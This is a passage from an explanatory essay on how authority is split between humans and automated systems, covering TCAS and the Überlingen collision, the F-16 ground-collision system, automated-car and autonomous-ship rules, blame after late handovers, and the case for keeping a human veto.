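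A gentle manoeuvre is enough if it begins promptly. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one crew starts to climb 5 seconds after an advisory issued 35 seconds before closest approach. TCAS is designed for a pilot who pulls up at a quarter of a g until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. That takes about 3 seconds, and the climb continues for the remaining 27. The aircraft gains roughly 710 feet, which is more than the 600 feet of separation that TCAS is designed to provide at this altitude. The gap grows to about 1,420 feet if the other crew descends in the same way, but there is no gap if the other crew climbs in the same way.

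Short instructions can still confuse people. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots did the opposite. A version published in 2008 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". Pilots had also ignored most advisories to reverse an existing climb or descent, so the designers made TCAS instruct the pilots of two converging aircraft to level off first, where there was enough room.

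### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft and was working at two desks while his colleague rested. A visual display would have alerted him to the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision, but technicians had switched it off. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert and tried to phone him but couldn't get through. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

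| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend, just as the Tupolev begins its descent |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the commander replies that the controller is guiding them down |
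| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The BFU found that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The TCAS instructions would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

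The Tupolev crew had reasons to follow the controller rather than TCAS. They had already begun to descend when TCAS told them to climb, and the controller then urgently repeated his instruction to descend. The international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. But the crew didn't take into account that TCAS had very probably told the other aircraft to descend. The controller couldn't know this, because TCAS didn't send its advisories to the ground.

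In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

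TCAS was the right authority for the last 35 seconds because it updates its measurements about every second and coordinates the two manoeuvres, while a controller works from a slower radar picture and has to speak to each crew in turn. Under the rule, though, pilots will usually obey a mistaken advisory too. The rule also depends on the controller hearing about the advisory. The Boeing crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, and another aircraft's call drowned out part of the message. The BFU therefore recommended developing an automatic link that sends advisories to controllers.

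The 2008 version of TCAS can detect when two aircraft are climbing or descending together because one crew hasn't followed its advisory, and can reverse the other crew's instruction. Airbus also offers an autopilot that flies the advisory itself. The pilot can still disconnect it, but the manoeuvre no longer depends on how fast the pilot reacts.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

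The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System doesn't wait for the pilot's consent, because the pilot may be unable to give it. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft went into a supersonic dive. His instructor, flying nearby, repeatedly called on him to recover. The calls were timely and clear, but the student couldn't respond. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

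By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s. The count involves some judgement because a pilot might have recovered without help at the last moment, though this is very unlikely if the pilot was unconscious.

The main design problem was nuisance activations. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The developers therefore ranked avoiding a crash third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system activates only after the point at which a pilot aware of the danger would have pulled up.

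The longer the system waits to act, the more likely it is that a pilot who has not pulled up has blacked out. Suppose the pilot has blacked out in one of every 10,000 steep dives. Four seconds before the last chance to recover, half of the conscious pilots may still be diving deliberately, so a system that acted then would be wrong about 5,000 times for each time it was right. Half a second before the last chance, perhaps only one of the conscious pilots has still not pulled up, so about half of the activations would be right.

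Acting so late leaves almost no margin for errors. If the stored map leaves out a new radio mast, the system can't avoid it. The system also relies on the aircraft being able to pull up very hard. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses roughly 140 metres of height if it pulls out at 5 g, but about 360 metres at 2.5 g, the usual design limit for an airliner. On an airliner, the system would therefore have to act more than two seconds earlier, when more pilots might still be about to respond. A false activation would also do more harm, because passengers who weren't wearing seat belts could be hurt.

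### The car's emergency manoeuvre

An automated car also acts first when a collision is imminent. Paragraph 5.3 of UN Regulation 157 requires it to brake, as hard as it can if necessary, and allows it to steer around the obstacle. It may cross into another lane only if this is at least as safe as braking and wouldn't cause another collision or force another driver to brake unmanageably hard. If the danger was within range of its sensors before it became an emergency, the car should aim to avoid such a swerve by slowing down earlier.

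The regulation's detailed provisions limit the driver's power to intervene during the manoeuvre, although its introduction describes the system as one the driver can override at any time. If the driver tries to switch the system off, the car may delay doing so until the danger has passed. The car may also weaken or ignore any steering, braking or acceleration by the driver that would cause an imminent collision.

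Provisions that let the car override the driver are justified when a driver looks up from a film, sees brake lights and swerves towards a motorcycle in the next lane. With three seconds or less left, the handover comparison favours the car by a wide margin. The provisions are harder to defend if the car has mistaken a sheet of plastic for a wall. The driver may recognise the plastic at once but be unable to stop the braking as a lorry approaches from behind. The braking is brief, however, since a car slowing at 9 m/s² from 130 km/h stops in four seconds.

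A designer could narrow the problem by distinguishing between kinds of driver input. If a driver steers towards an occupied lane, the car can detect the dangerous mistake. But a driver who firmly presses the accelerator while the car is braking for something it hasn't clearly identified may have seen something that the car hasn't detected. The regulation allows manufacturers to treat the two cases differently.

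### The ship master's authority

The ship code leaves much more authority with a human. The master stays responsible in every mode of operation and, under paragraph 8.7.3, should have the means to intervene when necessary. In paragraph 16.5, the IMO recommends that the override for autonomous navigation be simple to use, independent of the system it overrides, and able to give the human control immediately. Independence matters because a computer fault that steers the ship towards a shoal could also disable an override that runs on the same computer.

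The code combines several of the arrangements in the table. An autonomous navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it, which is a consent requirement. The system can then steer by itself under the approved plan, within set limits.

Suppose the limits allow a ship to stray half a nautical mile to either side of its route. The ship can steer around a single fishing boat without the master's approval. If a fishing fleet six miles ahead requires a two-mile detour, the ship has to alert the master and propose a new plan. At 12 knots, the master has up to half an hour to approve it, and the ship can slow down to allow more time.

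The code doesn't settle what should happen if the ship has to leave those limits to avoid a collision before the master can answer. Elsewhere it recommends that the navigation system be able to take avoiding action under the international collision rules. The sensible reading is that the ship should turn first and report immediately afterwards. An owner should write this into the concept of operations so that the master knows which turns the ship may make without approval.

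The IMO also recommends measures that would help prevent a conflict like the one at Überlingen. It should be possible to control the ship from only one place at a time, and both the ship and the remote operations centre should clearly show which place that is. The navigation system should coordinate with the ship's other systems so that they don't issue conflicting commands.

A master ashore who loses the communications link can't use the override but remains responsible for the ship. The fallback state limits the danger without giving the master any control. It would be fair to judge the master by what they did while they could still act, such as approving a route through waters where the ship had no safe fallback.

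### Blame after a late handover

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who supervise automated systems become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, she argues, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. A machine may control a vehicle for hours and hand it over seconds before a crash, but the person at the controls looks responsible. One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the surprised pilots stalled the aircraft.

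The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits her argument quite well. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was not merely a scapegoat, since she had been watching television on her phone. But prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had designed the one-second delay and chosen to rely on a single person to watch the road.

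In *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner also question how much blame belongs to the operator. They suggest that she came to trust the car because it drove well for long periods, and so left safety to it. They consider it unreasonable to expect people to detect an untrustworthy machine just because they have been told to. They also warn that an owner who knows about a system's defects can shift the risk to an operator who doesn't.

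In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and children in the Überlingen collision killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air navigation company of negligent homicide, which placed legal blame on the people who had organised the night shift. The public may still blame the person closest to an accident, even when a court divides responsibility carefully.

Elish's objection is strongest when a handover makes someone responsible without giving them enough time to act, but it doesn't show that handovers are always unfair. A driver who gets a minute's warning that a motorway section is ending, understands the warning and does nothing deserves some of the blame. The handover comparison gives a reasonable test. If a typical attentive person in the same position would probably have failed, most of the blame should fall on whoever designed the handover.

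### Immunity for users

The law can remove the user's liability, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act does while a car drives itself. The company behind the system then can't blame the user for the car's driving, so it has a reason to improve the car.

The protection ends with the transition period, and Elish's objection then applies again. Suppose a driver takes the wheel after nine seconds and drifts into another car five seconds later. Simulator evidence suggests that drivers may need more than half a minute to steer steadily again, so this driver may have responded as well as most people could. Courts could allow for this by comparing the driver with a competent person who had just taken over, rather than one who had been driving all along.

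Immunity may also make users less careful, as people can be when someone else bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Morris and colleagues describe how car insurers respond with a deductible, which leaves the customer to pay part of each claim. The equivalent for an automated car would be to protect users from blame for the car's driving but still give them a few easy duties, such as staying awake and responding to a transition demand.

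Airline pilots are protected in a different way, by a clear rule. A crew that follows a TCAS advisory against a controller's instruction has followed the correct procedure. Under US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". This seems fair, since pilots train for these advisories and have time to follow them. It would be much less fair to a motorist who has never practised an emergency takeover.

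### The case for keeping a veto

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best argument against removing the human's veto, even if late interventions are often harmful and people get blamed for them. On the flight before the first crash, the crew switched off the electric trim, which stopped the MCAS software from pushing the nose down. Trusting the software would not have helped them, because it was acting on false data.

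Whether a veto helps overall depends on how well people can tell right actions from wrong ones. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 automatic actions and 50 of them are wrong. With plenty of time, its supervisors might stop 40 of the wrong actions and mistakenly block 19 (2%) of the 950 right ones. If all these errors are equally harmful, the veto does more good than harm, because it prevents 21 more errors than it causes. In a rush, the supervisors might stop only 25 wrong actions and block 95 (10%) of the right ones, so the veto would do more harm than good.

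The veto should therefore be strongest where the supervisor has time to judge. A ship's master who has half an hour to consider a detour should be able to reject it. A driver whose car is already braking for a pedestrian should have less power to stop it, though the driver needs some way to override a car that keeps braking for an object that isn't there. The longer an automatic action continues or repeats, as it did on the 737 MAX, the more time the human has to understand it and the stronger the case for a veto.
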